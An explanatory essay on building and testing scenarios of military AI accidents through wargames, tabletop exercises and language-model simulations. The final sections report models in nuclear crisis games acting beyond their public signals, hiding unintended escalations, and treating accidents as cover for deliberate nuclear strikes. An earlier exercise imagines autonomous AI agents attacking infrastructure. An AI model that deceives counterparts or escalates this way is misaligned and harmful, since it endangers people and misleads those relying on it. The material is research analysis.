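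Montgomery and Nelson argue in Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* that numerical estimates of that likelihood are misleading, since nobody can settle a dispute between two subjective estimates. For example, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. Montgomery and Nelson also argue that people who see a danger act to reduce it, often in private, so outsiders judging from public threats tend to overestimate the risk. They recommend studying the pathways to war and looking for ways to close them. Baum, however, has defended subjective probabilities that analysts update as new information arrives.

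A scenario writer can use the formula without taking sides, because it shows how safeguards reduce the risk even when the probabilities are unknown. Halving the probability of any one link halves the probability of the chain, provided the others stay the same. For a single chain, the arithmetic therefore gives no reason to prefer one safeguard to another of equal strength. One may still be better, because an accident may also happen by other routes. Retraining the classifier on pictures of glare would prevent false alarms from glare. A rule that an officer must approve every launch could also stop false alarms from a software fault or a deceived sensor, so it is worth more if it works.

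### Rules for drafting

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson borrow their drafting rules from the study of counterfactuals, which are historians' imagined alternatives to what happened. A good historical counterfactual changes as little of the past as possible. Scenario writers, they suggest, should likewise aim for a "minimal rewrite of the future" and avoid heroic assumptions about technology. A story breaks this rule if it needs training data nobody could gather or a sudden leap in quantum computing.

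The organisations in a scenario have to be as believable as the technology. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly and sometimes give up halfway, so a story in which a rival has adopted AI perfectly and everywhere is unrealistic. An American system also has to pass through procurement, including testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The technology in the Global Eye scenario is fairly believable, because image classifiers that misread unfamiliar scenes already exist. The scenario is weaker on organisation, because Arnold and Toner do not say who tested the system or why those tests missed the glare. It would help to add that the contractor tested Global Eye over the Pacific in summer, and that the Pentagon moved the deployment date forward after a rival announced a similar system.

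Montgomery and Nelson also want writers to produce several scenarios, including commonplace ones, because a few exotic stories can draw attention away from more likely dangers. Global Eye, for example, could raise so many false alarms in bad weather that its crews stop trusting it and then miss a real launch. Or it might fire one interceptor at nothing, with no foreign reaction, and leave the Pentagon with an expensive investigation. A general may find these scenarios less interesting than a war with China, but they involve fewer steps and don't depend on a foreign government making a mistake. Some of Arnold and Toner's civilian stories are similarly ordinary. In one, a tanker hits debris in fog because its captain has come to rely on a vision system and sometimes doesn't post a lookout.

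Montgomery and Nelson acknowledge that decision-makers given several scenarios often focus on one, and that a large set can leave them less sure which is most likely. The writer can make their attention more even by giving the dull scenarios the same length and care as the dramatic one.

A scenario can also be too dull. Montgomery and Nelson quote the novelist Philip K. Dick, who held that science fiction needs a new idea that wakes the reader to a possibility. A scenario that repeats the Patriot's clock error in a newer machine is believable but adds little to the official inquiry. The glare story does contain a new idea, that a purely defensive weapon fired at nothing could look like the start of an attack. Montgomery and Nelson also advise writers to say which ideas they took from fiction. A writer who got the idea of an automated launch from a film should note this, so reviewers can check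 whether anything else supports it.

### Stories that test a theory and stories that explain a danger

Some writers use the same form for other purposes. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, wrote two fictional wars over Taiwan to test a theory of nuclear stability. The paradox is the idea that nuclear weapons deter all-out war between two states that have them, and thereby make smaller conflicts between them more likely. On the dominant "red-line" reading, fear of nuclear war limits escalation, so a small conflict has a negligible chance of becoming nuclear. On the "brinkmanship" reading, which Johnson argues for, every small conflict carries some nuclear risk that nobody fully controls, and states exploit that risk to win concessions.

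Each of his scenarios opens with a list of assumptions and a hypothesis. In the first, a "flash war" in 2030, the assumptions include rising tension over Taiwan and AI decision tools in both sides' nuclear command networks. At 06:30 a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel and sinks it. By 07:20 American software has detected suspicious movements of Chinese missile launchers and recommended a show of force, so the United States sends a bomber. Chinese software classifies the resulting American activity as a sign of a coming attack and recommends a limited conventional strike, which military leaders authorise at 07:50. Five minutes later the American software recommends a limited nuclear response. Millions of people die in the exchange that follows. National leaders authorise that exchange, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented it.

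In the second scenario, Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers attack an American aircraft carrier. American forces respond by bombing a base that houses Chinese nuclear submarines. This is a clear case of inadvertent escalation, because the Americans intend a limited response but Beijing sees an attempt to destroy its nuclear deterrent. China then attacks American bases and detonates a nuclear device high in the air off Hawaii.

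Stating the assumptions is useful because a reader can remove one and see how much of the story still holds. But the scenarios test the theory only weakly. Supporters of the red-line reading consider the risk negligible, not zero, so one imaginable route to nuclear war doesn't contradict them. Johnson lists unfalsifiable hypotheses among the weaknesses of fictional scenarios. His first hypothesis is that AI in nuclear systems makes an unintended detonation more likely. To examine that, he would have needed to write a version of the flash war in which the same boats collide but human staffs advise both governments without AI tools, and he did not.

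The flash war also has slips that Montgomery and Nelson's rules would catch. Johnson introduces the American software as a tool for non-lethal work such as logistics, but never explains how it came to give nuclear advice. In the story, Taiwan elects a president in early 2030, although its four-year cycle puts the elections in 2028 and 2032. The opening dates the war to 12 December, but the timeline dates it to 14 June. These slips don't refute the argument, but an officer who spots a wrong date may stop trusting the rest, so a timeline is worth checking line by line.

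*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses stories to explain dangers to a wide audience. One of them, "Automated Warfare", names no countries, dates or systems. In it, military leaders see that AI systems make better decisions than their staffs, and a new technology makes surprise attacks faster. The leaders don't trust their adversaries to hold back, so they reluctantly give the machines more control over retaliation. One day a system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates. The other side's machines respond, and the war is over before anyone understands how it began.

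This story is too general to test any particular safeguard. It doesn't name the radar, so a reviewer cannot check its range, and it covers the waves of automated retaliation in only a few sentences. It is better at explaining why sensible people would let a machine fire without asking them, a question Arnold and Toner leave open. Most of the story describes that decision, and each step is reasonable given what the leaders fear. A writer revising the Global Eye scenario could use the same reasoning to explain why Strategic Command gave up human approval.

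### Rewriting one link

To test a safeguard on paper, the writer changes one link and leaves the rest of the chain alone. In the original missile scenario, Global Eye fires by itself. In this invented variant, an officer must approve the launch:

> Global Eye reports six launches with high certainty. It cannot fire until the duty officer approves, and she has 40 seconds to decide. Her screen shows the same six tracks and the same certainty score. Global Eye has been right in every drill this year, so she approves.

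The interceptors fire, Chinese radar detects them, and the story continues as before. The new rule fails because the officer has nothing to check the machine against. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, calls the assumption that a human in the loop is a reliable safeguard "often overstated". Automation bias is especially strong when people have little time and a lot at stake. Arnold and Toner describe the same behaviour in another story, where ambulance dispatchers watch software send patients to a few overloaded hospitals but don't intervene, because its odd decisions had always turned out well before.

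A second variant gives the officer a separate radar display, which shows an empty sky. She now has a reason to refuse, and the writer has to decide what she does with two conflicting readings and 30 seconds left. The Federation of American Scientists warns that operators can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that has been wrong before. The writer therefore needs a third variant, in which the missiles are real but the radar has not yet detected them. If the officer waits for the radar, the interceptors launch too late. A safeguard that looks excellent in the glare story could do harm in this one, so a fair test includes both.

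The formula still lacks a value for the fraction of false alarms that officers would approve. The rule cuts the probability of this chain by only a tenth if they would approve nine out of ten, but by nine-tenths if they would approve one in ten. A written scenario can't be used to estimate that fraction, because its author decides what the officer does.

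## Playing the scenario with people

To learn what fraction of duty officers would approve a false launch, the analyst has to let other people make the decision in a game or tabletop exercise. The organisers' choices can shape the outcome before play begins. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the first political-military simulations, describes how two divisions of RAND built such games in the early 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. The history attributes this mainly to the greater realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. The players differed as well as the games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of game design. Still, a general who had seen only one of the games would have formed a very different idea of how a nuclear crisis unfolds from a general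 who had seen only the other.

### Choosing players and adjudicators

The best players for the Global Eye question would be serving missile-defence officers, who know what it is like to handle an alarm at the end of a long shift. Few organisers can get them, so former officials and researchers often play instead. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, did this in Aquatic Tiger, a two-day game about long-range underwater drones in a near-future conflict over Taiwan. A former senior Pentagon executive led the American team, and a retired defence intelligence analyst who had specialised in China's military led the Chinese team. A third team, called control, planned and ran the game. However much a retired analyst knows about Chinese forces, the moves are still an American's guess at what a Chinese commander would do. This matters for the Global Eye story because its weakest steps are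 the Chinese ones.

Wargamers usually call their own side Blue and the opponent Red. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a set of professional guidelines, advises organisers to put the sponsor and other interested parties on the Red team and never to let them play Blue or adjudicate. The office buying Global Eye, for example, should not play the system's operators, because it would like to see them handle the system well. On the Red team, it can use its knowledge of the system's weaknesses. The guidelines also recommend an independent board to review the assumptions, rules, play and analysis. They advise organisers to keep the game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the sponsor will accept the results, without letting those preconceptions drive the design. This advice is harder to follow, and organisers may be unable to do both if the sponsor's main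 preconception is that officers will catch the machine's mistakes.

Adjudicators can work from fixed rules or use their own judgement. Under fixed rules, two groups that make the same move get the same result, which makes their games easier to compare. Experts using their own judgement can handle moves the rules don't cover. If a player calls Moscow to ask whether Russian radar has also detected the launches, an expert could decide what the Russians say. Two experts might decide differently, so each should write down the reason for a ruling when making it. In a game about AI, adjudicators may also decide what the AI does, which gives them a lot of power over the result.

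### Putting the AI system into the rules

The simplest way to represent an AI system is to write rules for it. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes two RAND experiments that did this for combat vehicles. The experiments used a commercial tabletop wargame with modified rules and engagement statistics, the numbers that determine how well units fight. The new rules covered remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous vehicles, and vehicles with AI to help them keep track of their surroundings. American and enemy forces fought at the level of a company, a unit of perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers.

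In the journal version, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) call the AI capabilities "postulated" and present the work as an experiment in how to include them in a wargame. That modest claim is the right one, because if the designers decide that an AI vehicle spots the enemy sooner, it will tend to win more fights, and those wins reveal little about real vehicles. Players can still discover useful ways to use such vehicles, or find that an important rule depends on a number nobody has measured. But a game of this kind cannot reveal a technical fault that the designers left out of the rules. OR/MS Today's *Mosaic wargame series* (2019) gives a similar reason for including AI in wargames, which is that new technology brings little advantage by itself, so armed forces also have to work out how to use it.

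Alternatively, a member of the control team can play the machine. This needs few resources and is flexible, but a person playing an image classifier tends to make human mistakes. Few people would look at glare on the horizon and report six missiles with near certainty, so the controller needs a script drawn from real test failures.

A third option is to use real software. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that wargames need AI systems to reflect the role AI plays in real military processes, and that organisers need to calibrate those systems. An earlier game at George Mason University compared a human-led and an AI-led US National Security Council in a Taiwan crisis. According to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), China invaded Taiwan when it faced the more cautious AI council and backed down against the human one. One outcome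 for each council is too little evidence to separate the effect of the AI from chance.

Defense One (2025) warns that organisers who replace human actors with AI may learn more about how people deal with machines than about the problem in the game. That is a serious drawback in a study of Chinese strategy, but a study of automation bias is about how people deal with machines, so using real software there may be worth the extra effort.

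### When the designer puts the accident in

Suppose a naval game has a rule that autonomous ships fire first at any foreign vessel that comes within two miles. A patrol boat strays too close, an autonomous ship fires on it, and the two sides go to war. The organisers can report what the players did before and after the first shot, but they cannot report the shot itself as evidence that autonomous ships cause accidents, because they wrote it into the rules.

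A dice rule can hide the same mistake. Suppose a ship misidentifies a vessel whenever the adjudicator rolls a 1 on a ten-sided die, and each game includes 20 encounters. The chance of at least one misidentification in a game is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If the designers instead set the chance at 1 in 100 per encounter, the figure falls to about 18 percent. A report that "accidents occurred in almost nine games out of ten" would therefore only reflect the probability the designers chose. They could justify that probability with test data from a real classifier, but then the data would be the evidence for the accident rate, and the game would add nothing to it.

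The players' free choices are better evidence. Players might decide whether to switch on automatic firing, how close to send a patrol, and whether to believe the other side's apology. Organisers can get more of this evidence by letting players choose the system's settings. They can also run a second version in which a human crew fires the same mistaken shot, to see whether players respond differently. The game's report should print the rule that controls the AI's behaviour, so readers can see which events the players could have prevented.

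### RAND's war around the Senkaku Islands

RAND's best-known game on this subject appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), led by Yuna Wong. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong explains that the team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems.

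Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves in December 2020. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting decisions. The carrier was not modern enough for this to matter much. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to operate autonomously. China only watched the exercise.

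China next attempted a blockade, and its AI directed a single destroyer to close a single Japanese port. The Americans found this baffling, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which took casualties and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The Americans said that if play had continued, they would have considered attacking China's carriers.

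Wong recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". Her team had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much, but the game went differently. Players can produce outcomes that the organisers did not expect, which is harder for someone writing a scenario alone. However, the surprise also depended on China having a crewed submarine to lose. A scenario with only uncrewed submarines might have taken longer to produce a death.

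RAND's summary lists as a finding that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. But the blockade, the submarine campaign and the decision to sink a crewed submarine all look like fairly slow choices. The Sasakawa account puts more weight on the American failure to understand the blockade and on how easily players attacked machines with no people aboard. Both explanations could be right, since a fast exchange may have taken place within one of the broader moves, but they suggest different remedies. If speed was the main cause, governments should slow the machines down. If the players underestimated the effect of destroying an uncrewed ship, governments should tell each other how they would respond to such a loss.

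To interpret the blockade, an analyst also needs to know who decided what the Chinese AI would recommend. If the organisers supplied the odd order, they caused the confusion that followed. If the Chinese players chose it, the order may show how they expected an AI to behave. The account describes no AI malfunction in either case, and the attacks that brought on the war were deliberate, so the game is better evidence about inadvertent escalation than about AI accidents.

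RAND used the game to compare two ways of fighting. It expected less escalation if people made the decisions and machines faced the danger, because officers would have time to think and losing machines would not kill anyone. It expected more escalation if machines made the decisions and people faced the danger. The American and Japanese forces mostly fought the first way, and the Chinese forces the second. According to the Sasakawa account, the more cautious approach also left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves. The game only partly matched RAND's expectations, because the side that relied more on human decisions sank the crewed submarine.

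Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, though the rules did not force them to. But an opponent cannot see a software setting from outside, and China did little when the allied ships switched theirs. A follow-up game could test whether the signal works better if one side announces the change.

RAND calls the report an initial, exploratory examination and recommends games with other scenarios. According to the Sasakawa account, a wargame's outcome depends on who takes part.

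### What players know, and when they learn it

Organisers have to decide how much of the real world to put in the briefing. The Hoover Institution (2023), a research centre at Stanford University, gave the players of a US–China simulation a timeline of the crisis. In it, an unusually large group of Chinese bombers enters Taiwan's air defence identification zone in April 2026, and the United States announces a major package of missiles and command systems for Taiwan in May. Players understand such a setting quickly and can draw on what they know about the two countries. But they also bring their existing opinions about China, which may influence their choices more than anything the organisers want to test.

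The timing of injects matters just as much, especially in a game about trust. Watching Global Eye identify nineteen real launches in a row is different from reading that it is accurate. The organisers could therefore begin with a run of true alarms, introduce the glare without comment, and give each player 40 seconds on a real clock. Another true alarm should follow the false one, so that a player who rejects every alarm does not appear to have good judgement.

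The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used invented countries and preset events, called injects, in two tabletop exercises in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. All played Green, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange, had a territorial dispute at sea with Purple, a second nuclear power. The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups. They told one group about Purple's AI capabilities, which roughly matched Green's, and left the other uncertain about them. The briefings were otherwise identical.

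Purple's moves were also the same for everyone, although the players did not know this:

| Round | What Purple does | What the players choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enters a crisis with Orange, short of open fighting | Three responses from a menu of 24: diplomatic, informational, military and economic, each graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe) |
| 2 | Strikes an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing up to 20 of Orange's personnel and four of Green's | A military response, and which part of Purple's network of sensors, communications, computers and weapons to attack |
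| 3 | Strikes targets across Orange and Green, including early-warning radars, and threatens to use nuclear weapons | A further military response and target |

CSIS calls this a "1.5-sided" design because a human side faces a scripted one. The script makes the answers easy to compare, since every player responds to the same provocation. But the players' choices do not change the course of the conflict, so a player who offers talks in round 1 still sees missiles hit Orange in round 2. For that reason, it is a tabletop exercise with an experiment built in by the definitions used here, though CSIS calls it both a wargame and a tabletop exercise.

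Most comparisons between the groups showed no statistically significant difference. In round 1 both groups combined several kinds of response, and the average severity was similar. The groups also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's network they attacked or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. The spread of first-round responses did look different. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose ten responses at the lowest level, compared with four in the other group. Those who did not know chose level 3 more often, apparently to test what Purple could do. Level 3 made up 60 percent of their responses, compared with 36 percent for the players who knew.

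The significant difference came in round 3. Players who knew about Purple's AI favoured limited strikes and talked about leaving both Purple's leaders and its algorithms a way out, while those who did not know chose more aggressive conventional attacks, on the theory of "escalating to de-escalate". CSIS suggests that uncertainty about a rival's AI could become a new cause of inadvertent escalation. That risk would give governments a reason to tell each other something about the systems they use, even though secrecy might seem safer.

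In discussion, players raised ideas that the menu could not record. Some worried that an attack on Purple's communications would deprive its AI models of new information and make their advice worse. Players in both groups wanted to send more reconnaissance aircraft and sensors, but feared that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake this for preparations to attack. A scenario writer could build an accident around either possibility.

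CSIS's claim that AI "does not pose risks on its own" goes further than its experiment can support. Purple had AI in both versions, and no AI system failed in either. The experiment tested the effect of knowing more about a rival's AI, so it could not have detected the effect of having AI or of a malfunction. CSIS partly admits this in its list of limitations. It wants versions in which the rival has no AI or has more of it, as well as more players, members of the general public, and people from outside the United States. It also warns that age, gender and professional background could have affected the results, and that experts are often wrong.

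### An attack without a known attacker

RAND used its "Robot Insurgency" exercise to explore what a government would do if it could not tell an accident from an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each took two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

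In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the government confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through the world's digital systems and begun to take over factories, but nobody knows what they are trying to achieve.

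All four groups spent part of the first turn discussing who had carried out the attack, because each possibility required a response incompatible with the others. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government that mobilised against China in the first week would find it very hard to ask for that help a week later.

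The organisers had built the uncertainty into the scenario and listed attribution among the decisions for the first turn, so it is unsurprising that participants wanted to know who the attacker was. It is more informative that the possible responses conflicted and that participants looked for steps that would make sense in every case. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing ways to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also asked for a way to find out whether an AI attack was accidental or intentional, which the United States would also need after a real military AI accident.

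The four groups were quite different:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only in the fourth run did all the participants have government experience, while junior analysts made up three-quarters of the third. A concern that every group raised was probably not specific to one profession. But the fourth group may be a better guide to what an actual committee would discuss, and averaging its results with the others could hide that.

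Repeating the exercise also raised points that a single run might have missed. According to the detailed findings, one group noticed that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications network. This was a serious obstacle because all four groups had proposed responses that depended on rapid coordination with companies and foreign governments. In two of the runs, participants disagreed about whether the government should encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

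The organisers made small changes to the scenario and the proposed courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. This was sensible for an exploratory exercise, but it makes exact comparisons between the groups unreliable. To count approvals in a Global Eye game, organisers would need to finalise the briefing after a trial run and keep it unchanged.

### Recording the game and the debrief

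At each "Robot Insurgency" session, a notetaker recorded the issues participants discussed, the capabilities they wanted, and the plans they thought the government should have ready. The notes covered both the needs participants stated and those their conversation implied. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then reviewed the notes and picked out the main themes. This method suits a wide-ranging discussion, but the implied needs depend partly on the analyst's interpretation. Two analysts could read the notes separately and compare their lists before writing the report.

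CSIS collected more structured data by having players select responses from a menu and rate the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6. Those records are easier to count, but the menu limited players to 24 options. Players gave the reasons for their choices in the discussions, which provide the best explanation of the round 3 result.

A Global Eye game would need both kinds of record. The computer running the officer's display could log the time of every decision and which screens the officer opened first. Players should write down their reasons before anyone reveals that the launches were false, because people who know the outcome tend to remember having suspected it. The group discussion can come last. RAND's facilitators ended the second turn by asking participants to reconsider their first responses, and in some sessions they also asked what the government could have done before the crisis.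 Answers to that question might identify a safeguard that would interrupt the chain of events earlier.

### Cheaper workshops and more recent exercises

An organiser who cannot afford a game can hold an expert workshop, where specialists discuss how an accident might happen but don't play roles or make moves. RAND did this before its 2018 report on AI and nuclear war. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), the experts worried that better AI analysis of data from sensors and public sources could convince a country that its nuclear forces were vulnerable and push it towards drastic measures. They also imagined commanders launching strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received false information.

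A workshop is a cheap way to collect possible failures, and it can draw on knowledge that no single writer has. But participants don't have to act on the false advice, so their discussion gives little idea of how often a commander would accept it. Wong argues for games by citing a remark by Thomas Schelling, the Nobel laureate and RAND wargamer, that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. Game designers can still use a workshop to decide what to play. For example, they could turn the deceived AI assistant into an inject in a game with real officers.

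Other organisers, such as those of Intelligence Rising, spread the work of designing a game over many sessions. Repeated play also lets facilitators notice which situations recur with different players. Intelligence Rising is about competition between developers of advanced AI, however, so an analyst would have to adapt it a good deal to study how a particular weapon fails.

Armed forces have also begun to use AI to help run their games. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first such experiment, "Frontlines of Rasputitsa", held in Norway on 28 November 2025. It was meant to test whether people and AI could work together in wargaming, and to guide the centre's own training and planning. The organisers used AI in every aspect of the game at once, which may be an efficient way to look for uses but would be a poor way to study an accident. If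 the same kind of software helps to write the scenario, advise the players and rule on the results, the organisers will struggle to tell which of these uses caused a strange outcome.

Breaking Defense, an American defence news site, reported on a tabletop exercise about safeguards for uncrewed forces. Tom Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine commander, first drafted several confidence-building measures, ranging from an American statement of new norms to extensive negotiations with China. He and Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, then gathered experts to play out a South China Sea crisis set six years in the future. In the scenario, an American carrier group supports the Philippines, and the United States and China both deploy large numbers of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. To measure the effect of one of the confidence-building measures,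 organisers could run the crisis with it in place for some groups but not others, and have a drone make the same mistake in every game.

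## Playing the scenario with language models

Few organisers can gather enough officers or former officials to repeat a game many times, but a language model can play the same crisis hundreds of times in a few hours. Researchers can use the model as a player and treat its moves as a rough substitute for a person's. They can have it help the control team by writing injects or ruling on moves. Or they can study how the model itself behaves in a crisis. Many disputes about these games arise because readers take a study of the model as a forecast of what people would do.

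### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes wargames among eight invented nations, with goals and histories loosely based on real countries. In each game, one language model played all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model, GPT-3.5, summarised the consequences. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict. All five models tested showed some escalation, often through arms races and sometimes in sudden jumps. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The prompts stated that the models' actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

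The results depended heavily on the settings. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran the version with no initial conflict, using one small model, Mistral-7B. Its average escalation score was 6.37 per nation. Instructing the model to write down de-escalation strategies before choosing its actions reduced the score by 57 percent, to 2.76. Lowering its "temperature", which controls how random its output is, reduced the score by up to 48 percent. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8 percent.

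Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if one instruction can more than halve escalation, another might increase it, and a staff officer could write the harmful one by accident in a crisis. They also acknowledge that their game did not measure whether nations achieved their objectives, so a nation could have scored low on escalation by giving way.

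Unlike the previous two studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the models with people, using a scenario that includes a military AI accident. An American carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. In the first move, players recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever they recommend, the president uses the weapon, and it misfires and kills Chinese militia members. In the second move, the players must plan a response. The organisers randomly varied the weapon's stated accuracy, the crew's training and China's attitude.

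The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. China's attitude had a significant effect on their choices, but accuracy and training did not. That should worry an officer who hopes an honest accuracy figure will make commanders more careful.

Lamparth and colleagues then asked three models to simulate teams of six playing the same game. They found no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models did not come closer to the experts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon select targets automatically.

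Lamparth and colleagues found that the simulated discussions were poor, with players making short statements and rarely disagreeing, and called this a "farcical harmony". They also described every member of some teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in the teams' actions. These models would therefore have been useless for learning how a tired or inexperienced duty officer would respond to Global Eye's alarm. Lamparth and colleagues expect more capable models to produce better discussions, so an organiser should repeat the test with pacifists and sociopaths on any newer model before using it to stand in for people.

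### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, studied the models themselves in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

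Every turn had three phases. The model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it publicly signalled what it would do and privately chose an action, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, then saw each other's choices. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

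Separating signals from actions let Payne measure deception. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation. At the highest levels, 60 percent of its actions went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95 percent). The exception must be the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Payne counts every action at or above "Limited Nuclear Use" on the scale, but two of the higher actions are threats against cities or preparations for a strike. Since models made strategic threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, slightly fewer games may have included an actual strike. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. The models never chose any of the eight concessions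 and withdrawals on the list. The mildest action they took, which they chose 45 times, was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every one. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. The deadline scenarios were also more frightening. One told the players that their opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios.

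The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities carried much less weight in this calculation until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A model playing only to win therefore had good reason to use nuclear weapons, and it could see the resulting change in territory.

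### How the models handled accidents

Payne's games included an accident mechanism. When a player chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or higher, the software sometimes replaced it with an action one to three steps more severe. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. The affected player learned that the escalation was unintended, but the opponent saw only the action.

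Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The frequency of accidents that a designer puts into the rules is not evidence about real systems, but here it gives some indication of how the models assessed the danger. Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and the final turns could add at most 42 more. Accidents therefore affected roughly 15 to 17 percent of these actions, close to the rate for high risk, so the models probably kept escalating while rating the risk of miscalculation as high.

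Two of the three strategic nuclear wars began with accidents, both involving GPT-5.2. In one, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and the software moved the action up one step. In the other, it chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the software moved the action up three steps to an attack on cities. The paper nevertheless states in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic war. Anyone who reuses the data can preserve the distinction by keeping the intended and final actions in separate columns.

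The instructions prompted the models to consider revealing an accident, and they could have done so in their public statements, but none ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Several looked for ways to benefit from accidents. After one of its own, GPT-5.2 identified a "madman" window, in which its opponent might believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. On another occasion, it considered the risk that an accident had revealed how reluctant it was to escalate on purpose.

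Their opponents treated the accidents as intentional. After a Claude accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. That label may be too harsh on the opponents. If about 15 percent of Claude's high-level actions were affected by accidents and 60 percent went further than it had signaled, accidents could explain at most a quarter of those cases. So a rival that assumed Claude had gone further on purpose would usually have been right.

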